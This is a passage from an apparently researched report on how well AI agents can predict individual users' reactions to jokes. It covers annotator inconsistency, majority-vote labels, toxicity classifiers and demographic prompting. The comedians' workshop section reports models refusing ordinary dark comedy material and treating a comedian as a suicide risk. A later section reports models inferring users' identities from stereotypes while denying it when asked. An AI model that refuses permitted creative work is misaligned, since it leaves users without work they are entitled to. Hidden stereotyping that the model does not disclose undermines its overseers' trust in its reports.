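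Lasting differences between people can be roughly estimated to account for only about 19% of the variation in how they judge the same tweet. Two people disagreed 31.7% of the time, and one person disagreed with their earlier self 25.6% of the time. For yes-or-no labels, such rates are proportional to the variance, so about 81% of the variation would also appear if one person judged the same tweet repeatedly. The remaining 19% includes differences in general strictness as well as objections to particular tweets.

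The 19% may not apply to jokes in general, because the experiment was small and some annotators may have lost concentration. The labels were also binary, so if a remark falls just inside Ruth's line one week and just outside it the next, her label flips even though her feeling has barely changed. Tweets that divide annotators probably lie near many people's lines, where such flips are most likely. By contrast, Ruth's rating of the death joke could fall from 8 to 6 and she would still object to it.

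Annotators were about as inconsistent on questions that supposedly have right answers, so inconsistency is not specific to judgments of taste or offence. They gave the same label again 72.6% of the time when judging whether one sentence followed from another, and 80.5% of the time when judging whether a word referred to something.

Abercrombie and colleagues could not confirm that repeat ratings separate subjective texts from ambiguous ones. They had expected people to disagree with one another but stick to their own answers on subjective texts, and to contradict themselves as well on ambiguous or difficult ones. When two experts sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, their categories did not explain the patterns of agreement, and the experts often disagreed with each other.

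*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which sets out a statistical framework for human labelling, gives more reason to think that disagreement is partly stable. In its case study, disagreement came largely from annotators' lasting tendencies, and certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed or disagreed. This is compatible with the result on tweets, because a person can judge single items inconsistently and still show a clear tendency over a hundred of them. For example, Owen might change his mind about one joke on stammering but dislike most such jokes for years.

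### The ceiling on prediction

A person's inconsistency limits how accurately anyone can predict their reactions. Suppose Owen would find a certain joke offensive on 80% of days if he heard it afresh each time. Even an agent that knew everything about his lasting taste could do no better than to predict "offensive" every time, and it would be wrong on 20% of days.

A system's accuracy at predicting a person's answers can be slightly higher than the rate at which that person agrees with themselves, although researchers often use agreement between annotators as an upper bound. Two of Owen's answers would match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while the best predictor would be right 80% of the time. In general, if a person gives their more likely answer with probability *m*, the best predictor is right with probability *m*, and two of the person's answers match with probability *m*² + (1 − *m*)².

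For the tweets, the match rate of 74.4% implies an *m* of about 85% if annotators are equally inconsistent on every tweet. If they are certain about some tweets and toss a coin over the others, the ceiling drops to 74.4%. The ceiling is therefore between 74% and 85% for a predictor that knows each annotator's tendencies perfectly but knows nothing about the particular day. The calculation assumes that memory of the first answer did not affect the second, so the true ceiling is lower if annotators remembered and repeated some of their answers.

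The same calculation applies to a predictor that knows exactly how people in general react to each tweet but nothing about the individual. Different people agreed 68.3% of the time, so this predictor's maximum accuracy is somewhere between 68% and 80%. Perfect knowledge of an individual's lasting taste would therefore add at most about 17 percentage points on these tweets, and perhaps far less. For remarks that hardly anyone minds, a predictor can be more accurate because nearly everyone gives the same answer.

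This is a problem for an agent designed to be as funny as possible. Benign violation theory suggests that the funniest joke Owen would accept is close to his line, where his reactions are probably least consistent. More data about his taste would help the agent find the line but would not make his reactions there more consistent.

### Mood and occasion

Some inconsistency has causes an agent could in principle know about. Meaney and colleagues cite an experiment by Knegtmans and colleagues, who manipulated how powerful their participants felt. Those made to feel powerful found jokes about others funnier and less offensive. An experimenter can't change someone's lasting taste in an afternoon, so the result suggests that a temporary state can move a person's line. Owen might enjoy a joke about his colleagues on the day of his promotion and dislike it after his manager has told him off.

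A person's ratings can also change over time. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which annotators became less consistent with their own earlier ratings as the gap between ratings grew. The gaps ranged from a few minutes to a few days in one study and from a week to a month in the other. Neither study concerned jokes, and part of the change may be that people forgot their earlier answers. Opinions can also shift across a whole population. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that after events such as the #MeToo movement, annotators might agree with one another but no longer with the labels they gave years before.

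Repeat-rating experiments probably miss much of the effect of setting. Abercrombie's annotators did the same paid task on the same website both times, so the study didn't compare how they would rate a tweet when alone and when in front of a client. Someone rating 50 tweets for money also has less reason to pay attention than Ruth has when a joke touches on her father. Real users may therefore be more consistent than annotators about the subjects that matter most to them, but less consistent from one setting to another.

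Some changes in a person's ratings are real changes in taste rather than noise. Owen could explain in one sentence why he stopped enjoying jokes about death after his bad scan, but a system that has only his old ratings can't take that into account.

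## Why does a general standard of offensiveness miss the individual?

Most agents have never had a rating from Owen. They rely on other people's ratings, which developers merge into one standard and apply to every user. At each step of the merging, developers discard information an agent would need to predict Owen's reaction.

### From many ratings to one standard

Weerasooriya and colleagues point out that most datasets have only three to ten annotators per text. In the earlier example, five annotators rate the tax joke and three accept it. One of the two objectors ticks "offensive" because she dislikes jokes about death. The other ticks it because he thinks a tax question deserves a straight answer. The form records the same tick for both, so their reasons are already lost.

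The majority label then drops both objections and any record of who made them. According to Weerasooriya and colleagues, dataset creators typically remove the minority views before publication, so later researchers can't recover them. Creators also have a motive to remove dissenting annotators even earlier, because a dataset looks more reliable when its annotators agree. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that high agreement scores require eliminating divergent annotators or labels.

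A classifier, a program that assigns labels to new texts, then learns from the merged labels. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied how this affects its accuracy and confidence, using 20,148 social media posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three annotators. A classifier trained on the majority labels was right about 80% of the time on posts where the annotators had agreed and 58% where they hadn't. When it was wrong about posts on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was still 0.71.

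Muhumuza and colleagues also tried training on the share of votes for each label, which lowered that confidence to 0.65 but did not significantly improve accuracy. A third version had a separate output for each of 106 annotators. Its confidence on such errors fell to 0.50, but it was right on only 55% of the contested posts. The researchers had averaged the 106 outputs into one verdict, which they acknowledge can obscure minority views again. An agent would presumably avoid both hateful and offensive posts, so the border between the two matters little for jokes. The overconfidence matters more, because an agent gets no warning that a joke divides people if its classifier has lost the signs of disagreement.

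Preference training also misses the individual, because the reward model that scores the replies has no information about who will read them beyond what the conversation reveals. Muhumuza and colleagues suspect that reward models are overconfident in the same way, but they did not test any.

Training the agent against those scores can also exaggerate a small majority. If 60% of raters prefer a plain answer to one with a joke, the odds favour the plain answer by 1.5 to 1. In a common form of this training, a setting called β controls how closely the agent must stick to its earlier behaviour, and training multiplies the agent's original odds of giving the plain answer by 1.5 to the power of 1/β. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so an agent that began by giving the two answers equally often would end up giving the plain one 98% of the time. If β is 1, it would give the plain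 answer 60% of the time, matching the raters. Even then, chance would decide which users got the joke, since nothing in the training links the other 40% of raters to people like Owen.

### Ten jokes, each with a 30% minority

Suppose 30% of users object to each of ten jokes. Every joke gets the label "acceptable", and the agent tells all ten. The share of users who accept all ten depends on how the objections are distributed among users.

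| Who objects | Users who accept all ten jokes |
|---|---|
| Everyone has a 30% chance of objecting to each joke, independently | 3% |
| Half the users object to each joke with a 10% chance, the other half with a 50% chance | 17% |
| The same 30% of users object to every joke | 70% |
| Every user objects to exactly three jokes | 0% |

The 3% is 0.7 to the tenth power, or 2.8%, rounded. In every row, users accept seven jokes out of ten on average, and each joke gets the same 70–30 vote. A developer who kept the exact percentages could not tell the rows apart without also recording which annotator cast which vote.

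The rows also need different remedies. If the same people object to everything, the agent can ask each user once whether they want jokes of this kind and then be right nearly every time. If every user has three jokes they can't stand, a single question about sensitivity is useless, and the agent has to find out which three. Real users are probably somewhere in between.

### Scoring classifiers against people

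Around 2020, programs for detecting toxic comments looked close to perfect when tested against annotators' merged ratings. On a collection of 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, the best published model had a ROC AUC of 0.95, meaning it had a 95% chance of scoring a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) rescored such programs against the opinions of individual annotators.

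Because some votes are slips, they estimated each annotator's "primary label", the answer that person would give most often if they rated the same comment repeatedly. They could do this because Jigsaw's data contained about 100,000 repeat ratings. On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators had called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. By the same arithmetic as for Owen's repeated answers, they departed from their usual answer about 18% of the time. Correcting for that noise turns a six-to-four vote for "toxic" into an estimate that about 65% of annotators would usually call the comment toxic and about a third would not.

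When measured against these individual opinions, a popular type of model's score fell from 0.973 to 0.726. Gordon and colleagues found that even a hypothetical program that always knew the majority verdict would score only 0.734. When an individual would have called a comment toxic, the majority verdict agreed only 49% of the time. The same correction barely changed the results for a task with settled answers, identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses. The hypothetical program was still 99.7% accurate on that task.

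The exact size of the drop is uncertain. A second way of estimating the noise gives the imaginary program a score of 0.806. The researchers also checked their method on 577 comments that at least one person had rated three or more times. Their correction closed only about a third of the gap between the score against single ratings and the score against people's usual answers, so it may still count some slips as opinions and make the programs look worse than they are.

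An obvious remedy is to give each person their own cutoff. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 Americans to rate 20 comments each and say whether they personally wanted to see them online. They compared the answers with scores from Perspective, Jigsaw's widely used toxicity classifier. The best shared cutoff was right 37% of the time. Personal cutoffs averaged 68%, which the researchers report as an 86% improvement.

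The gain from personal tuning over a sensible general cutoff is probably much smaller than the 31 percentage points in that comparison. The general cutoff was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The researchers had chosen the cutoffs to maximise F1, a measure that gives no credit for correctly leaving a comment alone and so favours removing too much. They also fitted each personal cutoff to about 20 comments and do not describe testing it on new ones.

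Like the single sensitivity score discussed earlier, a personal cutoff adjusts only for how strict a user is. If the classifier scores the stammering joke as worse than the death joke, a cutoff between the two suits Owen by blocking only the stammering joke. No cutoff suits Ruth, because any that blocks the death joke also blocks the stammering joke.

Individual taste doesn't explain some of Perspective's mistakes. It gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a toxicity score of 0.83, though every rater found the comment harmless. A better classifier can fix such mistakes, but the loss that Gordon and colleagues measured would remain even if the classifier matched the majority verdict perfectly.

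Newer models have the same difficulty. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, had three language models from 2024 label texts for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. Disagreement among the annotators was by far the best predictor of whether a model's label matched a given annotator's. The researchers note that this is partly unavoidable, because one label can't match every annotator when their labels differ.

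*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) keeps more of the annotators' disagreement during training. It groups annotators who tend to agree and trains a model for each group, which worked better than training on majority labels. It then combines the models' answers by majority vote, so every user still gets the same verdict.

Individual ratings can still be predicted, though imperfectly. *Venire* (2024), a system for helping online moderators, used the ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected. Its model predicted individual annotators' ratings with 82% accuracy and majority verdicts with 86%. Predicting individual ratings was possible only because the dataset kept each person's ratings separate.

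### "Apply our rule" and "say what you think"

Annotators can disagree because somebody made a mistake or because they hold different views, and how much each matters to a developer should depend on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of asking for labels. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply a written rule whatever they think of it, so disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap. In descriptive labelling, they give their own opinion, and disagreement may be what the researcher wants to learn about.

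To illustrate the difference, they had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The last column shows Fleiss' kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

| Instruction | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
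| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition made no difference, apparently because people relied on their own views instead. The detailed guidelines produced high agreement, but only about what the guidelines meant. The experiment gives no reason to think that people given the guidelines felt more alike about the tweets than people given the short definition.

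Suppose Ruth had worked as an annotator under guidelines that allowed jokes about death unless they mocked a particular dead person. She would correctly label the tax joke acceptable, even though it upset her. An agent that had learned from every label she produced would therefore tell her the joke.

Descriptive labels have the opposite problem when a company needs a rule. A filter trained on what hundreds of annotators personally disliked doesn't follow any written rule, so the company can't tell a user why the filter blocked one joke about landlords and allowed another. Röttger and colleagues complain that many dataset creators never decide which kind of label they want. The resulting labels neither record a clear range of opinions nor apply one rule consistently.

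### The models' own taste

A language model that knows nothing about a user still has to choose between jokes, and its choices differ from people's in consistent ways. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) tested this with Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with a deliberately tasteless phrase. In the online version, a player sees one prompt and ten possible endings and picks the funniest. They gave 4,947 of these rounds to five models current in early 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, xAI's Grok 4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They ran every round twice with the cards in a different order, and 9,612 of the resulting 9,894 rounds were valid.

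The models picked the same card as the human player in 13% to 18% of rounds, where random choice would get 10%. Any two models picked the same card as each other in 21% to 45% of rounds. Some of this agreement between models would arise even if they understood people very well, so it may not all reflect a shared machine sense of humour. For example, two programs that always chose the card most popular with players in general would agree every time and still match few individual players.

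A baseline program ignored the prompt and chose whichever card had won most often in other rounds. It matched the player's choice 19% of the time, which was better than all five models. But this general measure of what players find funny was still wrong about the individual player in about four rounds out of five.

The models' preferences depended partly on crude features, namely a card's position in the list and its topics. DeepSeek favoured the third card and Grok the last. Every model except GPT chose jokes about bodies and sex more often than people did, and all five chose fewer about politics or about identity, such as race and gender. A simple formula that used only each card's position and topics could predict 17% to 36% of a model's choices. When the order of the cards changed, each model repeated its own choice in only 50% to 63% of rounds.

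Only one person played each round, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. If two players would agree 15% of the time, the models match a player about as well as another player would. Cards Against Humanity also attracts people who like tasteless jokes. The models' instructions allowed profanity and political incorrectness, so their taste may be different in ordinary conversation.

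In 2023, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues ran workshops where 20 professional comedians wrote material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard (*A Robot Walks into a Bar*, 2024). Six called the output bland or generic. One likened it to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". A comedian who writes dark material found that the model stopped producing it, apparently because it treated him as a suicide risk. Another couldn't get the model to write a monologue about Asian women, though a different participant easily got one from the perspective of a white man.

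These comedians already used AI in their work, so they may have been more sympathetic to it than most comedians, but the researchers had expected complaints about blandness and censorship and asked about both. The comedians also wanted material to perform, not a program to joke with, and the models they used are now old. When compared with the card game results, their complaints suggest that models' default taste has changed or depends heavily on the instructions. By 2026 the models were choosing plenty of crude jokes, but they still avoided politics and identity more than players did.

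Mirowski and colleagues partly blame training. Companies adjust their models to feedback that is supposed to represent a global community, and the training reward doesn't account for the relationship between a joke's teller and its audience. One comedian thought that material designed to suit everybody probably wouldn't be anyone's favourite.

### The case for a general standard

A general standard is still useful, partly because a joke can affect people other than the user. Owen might enjoy a joke about a named colleague, but the colleague hasn't agreed to be its subject, and Owen may forward it to the whole office. An agent that considered only Owen's taste would ignore the colleague's interests.

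A general standard also makes an agent more predictable. The accountancy firm that offers the tax assistant needs to know roughly what it will say to clients before they use it. Social media companies have a similar need, and Röttger and colleagues cite their content policies to show that one consistent behaviour can be useful even where several would be defensible. When an agent knows nothing about a user, the majority verdict is its best guess. In the ten-joke example, that guess was right about the average user seven times out of ten.

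Outsiders can also audit a general standard by giving an agent the same thousand jokes and comparing its behaviour with its published rules. If the agent adapts to each user, an auditor has to imitate many kinds of user, and nobody can check a complaint without seeing the history behind it. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines let people review and challenge the belief they contain. People can do this only if they have access to the guidelines. In 2021, the public saw the 300-page guidelines that Facebook's moderators were using only because a whistleblower leaked them.

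A majority label has few of these advantages. It is the same for everyone, but nobody can look up the reason for it, and it depends on who voted. Muhumuza and colleagues cite an argument by Fleisig and colleagues that the majority may be systematically wrong about a statement that targets a group that few annotators belong to. *Jury Learning* (2022), a follow-up by Gordon's group, models each annotator separately so that developers must state whose views should settle a disagreement. *The Consensus Trap* reports that changing the makeup of such a jury of annotators altered 14% of toxicity verdicts.

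Even a well-written standard, backed by a carefully chosen jury, only determines what an agent may say to people in general. It could reasonably forbid the joke about Owen's colleague even if Owen would laugh at it. It would probably allow the tax joke, which mocks nobody, but the agent would still have to work out whether to tell it to Ruth.

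## How much does knowing someone's background help?

To decide whether to tell Ruth the tax joke, an agent could start with facts that companies often already have, such as a user's age, sex and country. Several large studies have measured how much people from different backgrounds differ, on average, in how they rate offensive language. Those studies asked about offence rather than amusement, so they can't show whether groups also laugh at different things. *How should my chatbot interact?* (2019), a survey of chatbot design, lists adapting humour to the user's culture as a challenge.

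### Age, race and country

POPQUORN is a collection of ratings by Americans whose sex, age and race matched the national population. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) had 262 of them rate 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). They then estimated how much each characteristic changed a rating when the comment and the person's other characteristics stayed the same.

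| Comparison | Difference in rating |
|---|---|
| Black raters against White raters | +0.29 |
| Aged 60–64 against the youngest group | +0.31 |
| Aged 60–64 against 25–29 | +0.49 |
| Women against men | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Graduate degree against high school | +0.05 (not significant) |

The scale is four points wide, so the gap between Black and White raters is about 7% of its range. Even these gaps may be overestimates. The calculation allowed for differences between comments but apparently not for how strict each rater was, so a few unusually strict people in their early sixties could have produced part of the age difference. Pei and Jurgens also favoured borderline comments because they expected background to matter most there.

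The gaps between cultures are similar in size. D3CODE's participants came from eight world regions. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) reports their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, which were 1.19 in Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America and 0.80 in both Oceania and East Asia. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. But the widest gap, 0.39, is less than a third of the typical spread of ratings within a region.

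Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in these ratings, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. If the first figure reflects how strict each person is in general, as it usually does in this kind of model, only about 8% of the lasting differences in strictness lie between countries and regions. The true share may be higher, because everyone in the study read English fluently and had joined an online survey panel, which probably made participants from different countries more alike than the general populations of those countries.

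A region's average strictness is also a poor guide to which remarks people there will find offensive. Among the comments that divided regions most, Davani and colleagues list one complaining about transgender athletes and feminism. Most raters in North America and Oceania found it offensive, while most in Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa did not. Another comment taunted Trump's supporters about a Christian whom the commenter called a child predator. Most raters in Oceania, one of the two most lenient regions on average, found it offensive, while most in the Arab region, the strictest, did not. People in a region thus seem to be sensitive about particular subjects, as Ruth and Owen are. However, some comments had only three raters from a region, so one person could have decided the region's result.

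### Baseline, deviation and residual

Wang and colleagues set out why such differences help so little with one person. They divide a judgement into three parts:

*y = c(x) + δ(x, z) + ε*

Here *y* is 1 if the person finds text *x* offensive and 0 if not. The baseline *c(x)* is the share of people in general who would find it offensive. The demographic deviation *δ(x, z)* is how much that share differs among people with the person's demographic profile *z*. The residual *ε* is whatever remains.

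Suppose 40% of people would find the tax joke offensive, but 50% of people with Ruth's profile would. The baseline is 0.4 and the deviation is +0.1. Ruth is offended, so her judgement is 1 = 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5, where the last term is the residual. Her neighbour has the same profile but isn't offended, so the neighbour's judgement is 0 = 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5. In both cases the residual is five times the size of the deviation. It includes each woman's reaction to this particular joke, the part of her strictness that her profile doesn't explain, and her mood that day.

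The real deviations are small too. Wang and colleagues reported that any single characteristic explained at most 6.2% of the variation, a figure that came from D3CODE. The highest figures for POPQUORN and DICES were 2.6% and 1.7%. If a text offended half of all people, and a characteristic that explained 6.2% of the variation divided them into two equal groups, the text would offend about 62% of one group and 38% of the other. An agent that knew a user's group would guess right 62% of the time instead of 50%. At 1.7%, it would be right 57% of the time.

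Two people from the same group agreed only slightly more often than two people from different groups, by at most 3.1 percentage points. Several characteristics together might explain more, but few raters share any given combination, so its effect is hard to estimate.

People's reactions to most texts aren't evenly split, so even a real difference between groups may not change the prediction for an individual. If a joke offends 20% of people in general and 30% of people who share a user's background, the best guess is still that it won't offend that user.

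### What the profile added

Wang and colleagues tested this with language models on all three datasets. They gave only instructions to nine models, which ranged from small open models to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5. They trained four smaller models, first on examples and then with rewards for correctly predicting individual annotators' judgments.

Each model estimated what share of people would find a text offensive, then predicted one annotator's answer. In one version, the model received only the text. In another, it also received the annotator's profile and had to state whether that person would be more or less offended than most. In the last, it first had to describe how someone with that profile might read the text.

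| | Text only | With profile | With profile and written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy for individuals, prompted models | 58.7% | 58.9% | 58.8% |
| Balanced accuracy for individuals, trained models | 58.3% | 58.0% | 56.5% |
| Error for the whole population, prompted models | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| Error for the whole population, trained models | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on people who were offended and its accuracy on people who weren't, so random guessing scores 50%. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people who objected. With profiles, the models were much better at estimating that share but still about as bad at predicting individuals.

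Individual predictions did improve on one measure, the prompted models' F1 score, which rose from 0.410 to 0.426, a statistically significant gain. But F1 rewards flagging too many texts, as it did with Kumar and colleagues' cutoffs, and balanced accuracy hardly changed, so the models may simply have called more texts offensive.

A larger model might not solve the problem. When given only the text, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 58.3% on predictions for individuals, and one with 122 billion scored 57.9%.

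### Why averages are easier to predict

When researchers average many people's answers, the individual residuals tend to cancel out, because some people are more offended than their profile suggests and others less. The group's deviation remains, because everyone in the group shares it. If the residuals are independent and each has variance σ², their average over *n* people has variance σ²/*n*.

In the tax joke example, an agent without profiles predicts that 40% of people like Ruth will object, when 50% would. That mistake adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected squared error, whether the agent is predicting one person's answer or the average of many. The variance of one person's yes-or-no answer adds another 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the variance of the average shrinks as it includes more people.

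| People averaged | Error without profile | Error with profile | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2600 | 0.2500 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.0350 | 0.0250 | 29% |
| 100 | 0.0125 | 0.0025 | 80% |

The profile removes 0.01 in every row. A company deciding how its agent should treat thousands of customers has good reason to care about that reduction, but for an agent talking to Ruth, the top row always applies.

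Averaging is only part of the reason the population estimates improved. Models that saw only the text overestimated how much people agree. For 37% of the texts, they predicted that fewer than 10% of people would object, but this was true of only 17% of the texts. With profiles and written reasoning, the 37% fell to 26%. Some of the benefit therefore came from making the model account for differences between people, which a developer could perhaps do without knowing anything about the user.

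The models were much worse at predicting how a particular person would differ from the majority. In one test on POPQUORN, Wang and colleagues replaced each of these predictions with one the model had made for a randomly chosen text. In three of the four setups, the replacements gave a higher F1 score for individuals than the original predictions.

### Asking a model to answer as someone else

Demographic prompting means giving a language model a person's demographic profile and asking it to judge as that person would. Its average effect across everyone could hide large benefits for some groups and harm to others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) looked for such differences between groups in 23 open models that rated texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy.

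Researchers compared the spread of a group's ratings with the spread a model predicted, because an average can hide disagreement. In one case, four men and four women rated a comment about laws on women's bodies. The men all chose the second-lowest or the middle rating. Two women chose the lowest, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups had the same average, but a model asked for "a woman's" rating would have had to represent women at both ends of the scale. Llama 70B, asked to answer as a woman, put 84% of its prediction on the lowest rating, "not offensive at all".

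Adding a profile brought the answers of base models, which have learned only to continue text, closer to those of every group they were asked to imitate. The answers of instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, barely changed on average. They moved slightly closer to those of White annotators and men, and further from those of Asian annotators, Black annotators and women.

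Asking a model to answer as a member of a demographic group did the most harm when predicting offensiveness. Asking an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black annotator lowered its similarity score with Black annotators by 0.074, on a range from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to moving about 30% of its predicted ratings one step further from theirs on the five-point scale. For Black women, the score fell by 0.087.

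The models seem to have followed a stereotype that exaggerated the differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but the profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women differed from the average by only 0.003, but their profile raised the ratings by 0.039. For Black annotators, exaggeration alone can't explain why the profile made the predictions less accurate, because a rise of 0.080 is closer to the real difference of 0.052 than no rise would be. But higher ratings were generally further from people's real ones, which suggests that the models were already overrating offensiveness before they saw any profile.

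Occhipinti and colleagues estimated each group's spread from only a few ratings per text, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Even so, the result gives developers reason to doubt that adding a user's ethnicity to an agent's instructions can only help.

Trained models can make better use of the same information than prompted ones. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, found that profiles made all three of their prompted models worse at ranking POPQUORN comments by offensiveness but improved most of the models they trained. Their own method uses the profile mainly when the prediction from the text alone is uncertain, and it raised one model's ROC AUC from 0.716 to 0.757. However, they also found that profiles can make predictions worse on texts where people mostly agree.

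### A more favourable result

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, found background information more useful. Using ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected, they gave their model a written description of each annotator, covering race, gender, age, education, politics, religion, sexual orientation and parental status. They also had answers to a short survey about which kinds of site people used, whether technology improved their lives, whether they had seen or received toxic comments, and whether they thought such comments were a problem.

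| Information given to the model | Average error for an individual, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.88 |
| Text and demographics | 0.79 |
| Text and survey answers | 0.79 |
| Text, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Text, race, social media use and view of toxic comments | 0.79 |

Survey answers helped as much as demographics, and using both cut the error by 22%. Two survey answers and one demographic fact did as well as the full demographic description, which matters for privacy. The most useful single item was whether the person thought toxic comments were a problem, which is an attitude rather than a background fact, but alone it reduced the error only from 0.88 to 0.87. Models given only a person's age or gender did worse than the model given no information about the person.

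Part of the gain may come from the model recognising individual annotators. Fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of answers fitted more than one annotator, so a full description nearly identified a person. Each annotator had rated about 20 comments, and Fleisig and colleagues don't describe keeping anyone's ratings entirely out of training. The model could therefore have learned how a particular annotator rated some comments and used that to predict their other ratings. However, adding an identification number for each annotator made the predictions worse, which would be surprising if the model was good at recognising individuals. Fleisig and colleagues suspect that language models make poor use of arbitrary numbers.

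Fleisig and colleagues report that *Jury Learning*, a system designed to use individual annotators' identities, had an error of 0.81 on the same data when it used demographics alone and 0.61 when it used demographics and identities together. Occhipinti and colleagues cite work by Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) in which people's own past ratings predicted their judgements better than demographics did.

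The survey result is probably more useful to an agent than the demographic one, because a user can answer a question about what bothers them without revealing their race or religion. But even the best model's predictions were off by 0.69 points on average, more than twice the gap between Black and White raters in POPQUORN.

### Stereotypes and the majority's taste

Some people would object to guesses based on their background even if the guesses were more accurate. Suppose Joan, who is 63, spent thirty years on fishing boats and swears constantly. An agent has learned that people her age are easily offended, so it tells her clean jokes and saves the rude ones for her granddaughter. The agent may be right about most people her age, but it has treated Joan as a typical 63-year-old when it could have asked her what she finds funny.

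If Joan compares screens with her granddaughter and sees that the agent treats them differently, she may well be offended. On McTernan's account, the agent has slighted her standing as someone who can take a joke, and on Liu's it has broken a norm against judging people by their age. Joan usually won't find out, but that hardly makes her treatment fairer. The student who greeted Liu in Japanese was also guessing from someone's identity. None of the studies of group differences measured how often users take offence at such guesses, so this part of the objection rests on argument and example.

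Telling a model not to stereotype may not stop it from doing so. Wang and colleagues' prompt told models never to infer an opinion from an identity, but one of their trained models still suggested in its written reasoning that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offence. The same reasoning also included the correct and useful inference that a Canadian would mind a post attacking Canadians.

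Deleting a user's profile is not enough to stop a model from stereotyping them. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) examined conversations in which users never stated their identity but the content fitted a stereotype. The models' internal representation of the user shifted towards the stereotyped group. Yet when asked directly about the user, the models named that group at most 2% of the time, so a developer who relied on their answers would have missed the shift.

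Defenders of using demographic information reply that an agent that ignores background isn't neutral. When given no user profile, all the instruction-tuned models Occhipinti and colleagues tested matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones. If White users find a remark acceptable and Black users tend not to, an agent that treats everyone alike will offend Black users more often, and its developer may never notice if Black users are a minority of its customers.

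This reply is right about the problem, but it doesn't justify demographic prompting, which moved the same models' answers even further from those of Black annotators. It better supports recruiting more varied annotators and checking separately how often an agent offends each group, neither of which requires the agent to guess how Joan feels from her age. Davani and colleagues similarly caution that their regional results are not meant to define users' preferences.

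Fleisig and colleagues offer a way to consider groups without profiling the user. A second part of their system predicts which group a text is about, and then how members of that group would rate it. This cut the error in predicting those members' average rating from 0.76 to 0.59. An agent could similarly give weight to how people who stammer tend to take a joke about stammering, without having to guess whether Owen is one of them.

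The method does little to predict how someone will react to the tax joke, because the joke isn't about any demographic group. A profile of the user wouldn't help much either. The researchers recorded their annotators' age, race, education and sometimes religion, but not whether any of them had just lost a parent, which could affect how they took the joke.

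## Can a system learn a person's taste from past ratings?

An agent can use a person's ratings of earlier jokes without knowing their age, country or anything else about them. Collaborative filtering, a method behind many film and music recommendations, predicts how someone will rate an item from the ratings of people who have agreed with them before. It needs no theory of humour or description of the jokes. It assumes that two people who gave similar ratings to ten jokes will probably rate an eleventh similarly.

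### A hundred jokes and a rating bar

In *Eigentaste*, Goldberg, Roeder and colleagues (2001) tried the method on Jester, a website that recommended jokes. Visitors read one joke at a time and rated it by clicking on a bar from −10 to +10. In about two years, 57,000 people gave some 2.5 million ratings to a hundred jokes.

Many recommenders combine two of the methods that Ekstrand, Riedl and Konstan (2011), in *Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, cover in their survey. Baseline predictors use averages, and dimensionality reduction describes people and items by a few numbers each. The combination is a sum:

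*predicted rating = overall mean + person's leaning + joke's leaning + match*

As in the earlier table of Ruth's, Owen's and Priya's ratings, a leaning is how far ratings usually fall above or below the overall mean. The match estimates the leftover.

A program calculates the match by giving every person and every joke a short list of numbers, often called hidden traits. It multiplies each of the person's numbers by the joke's corresponding number and adds the products. Nobody decides in advance what the traits mean. The program starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until the sums are close to the known ratings, usually with a penalty for large numbers to avoid fitting chance patterns.

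Suppose there are two traits, and the program has estimated their values as 2 and 0.5 for the tax joke, 1.5 and −1 for Owen, and −1 and 1 for Ruth.

| | Owen | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Person's leaning | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Joke's leaning | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Match | (1.5 × 2) + (−1 × 0.5) = +2.5 | (−1 × 2) + (1 × 0.5) = −1.5 |
| Predicted rating | +2.0 | −2.0 |

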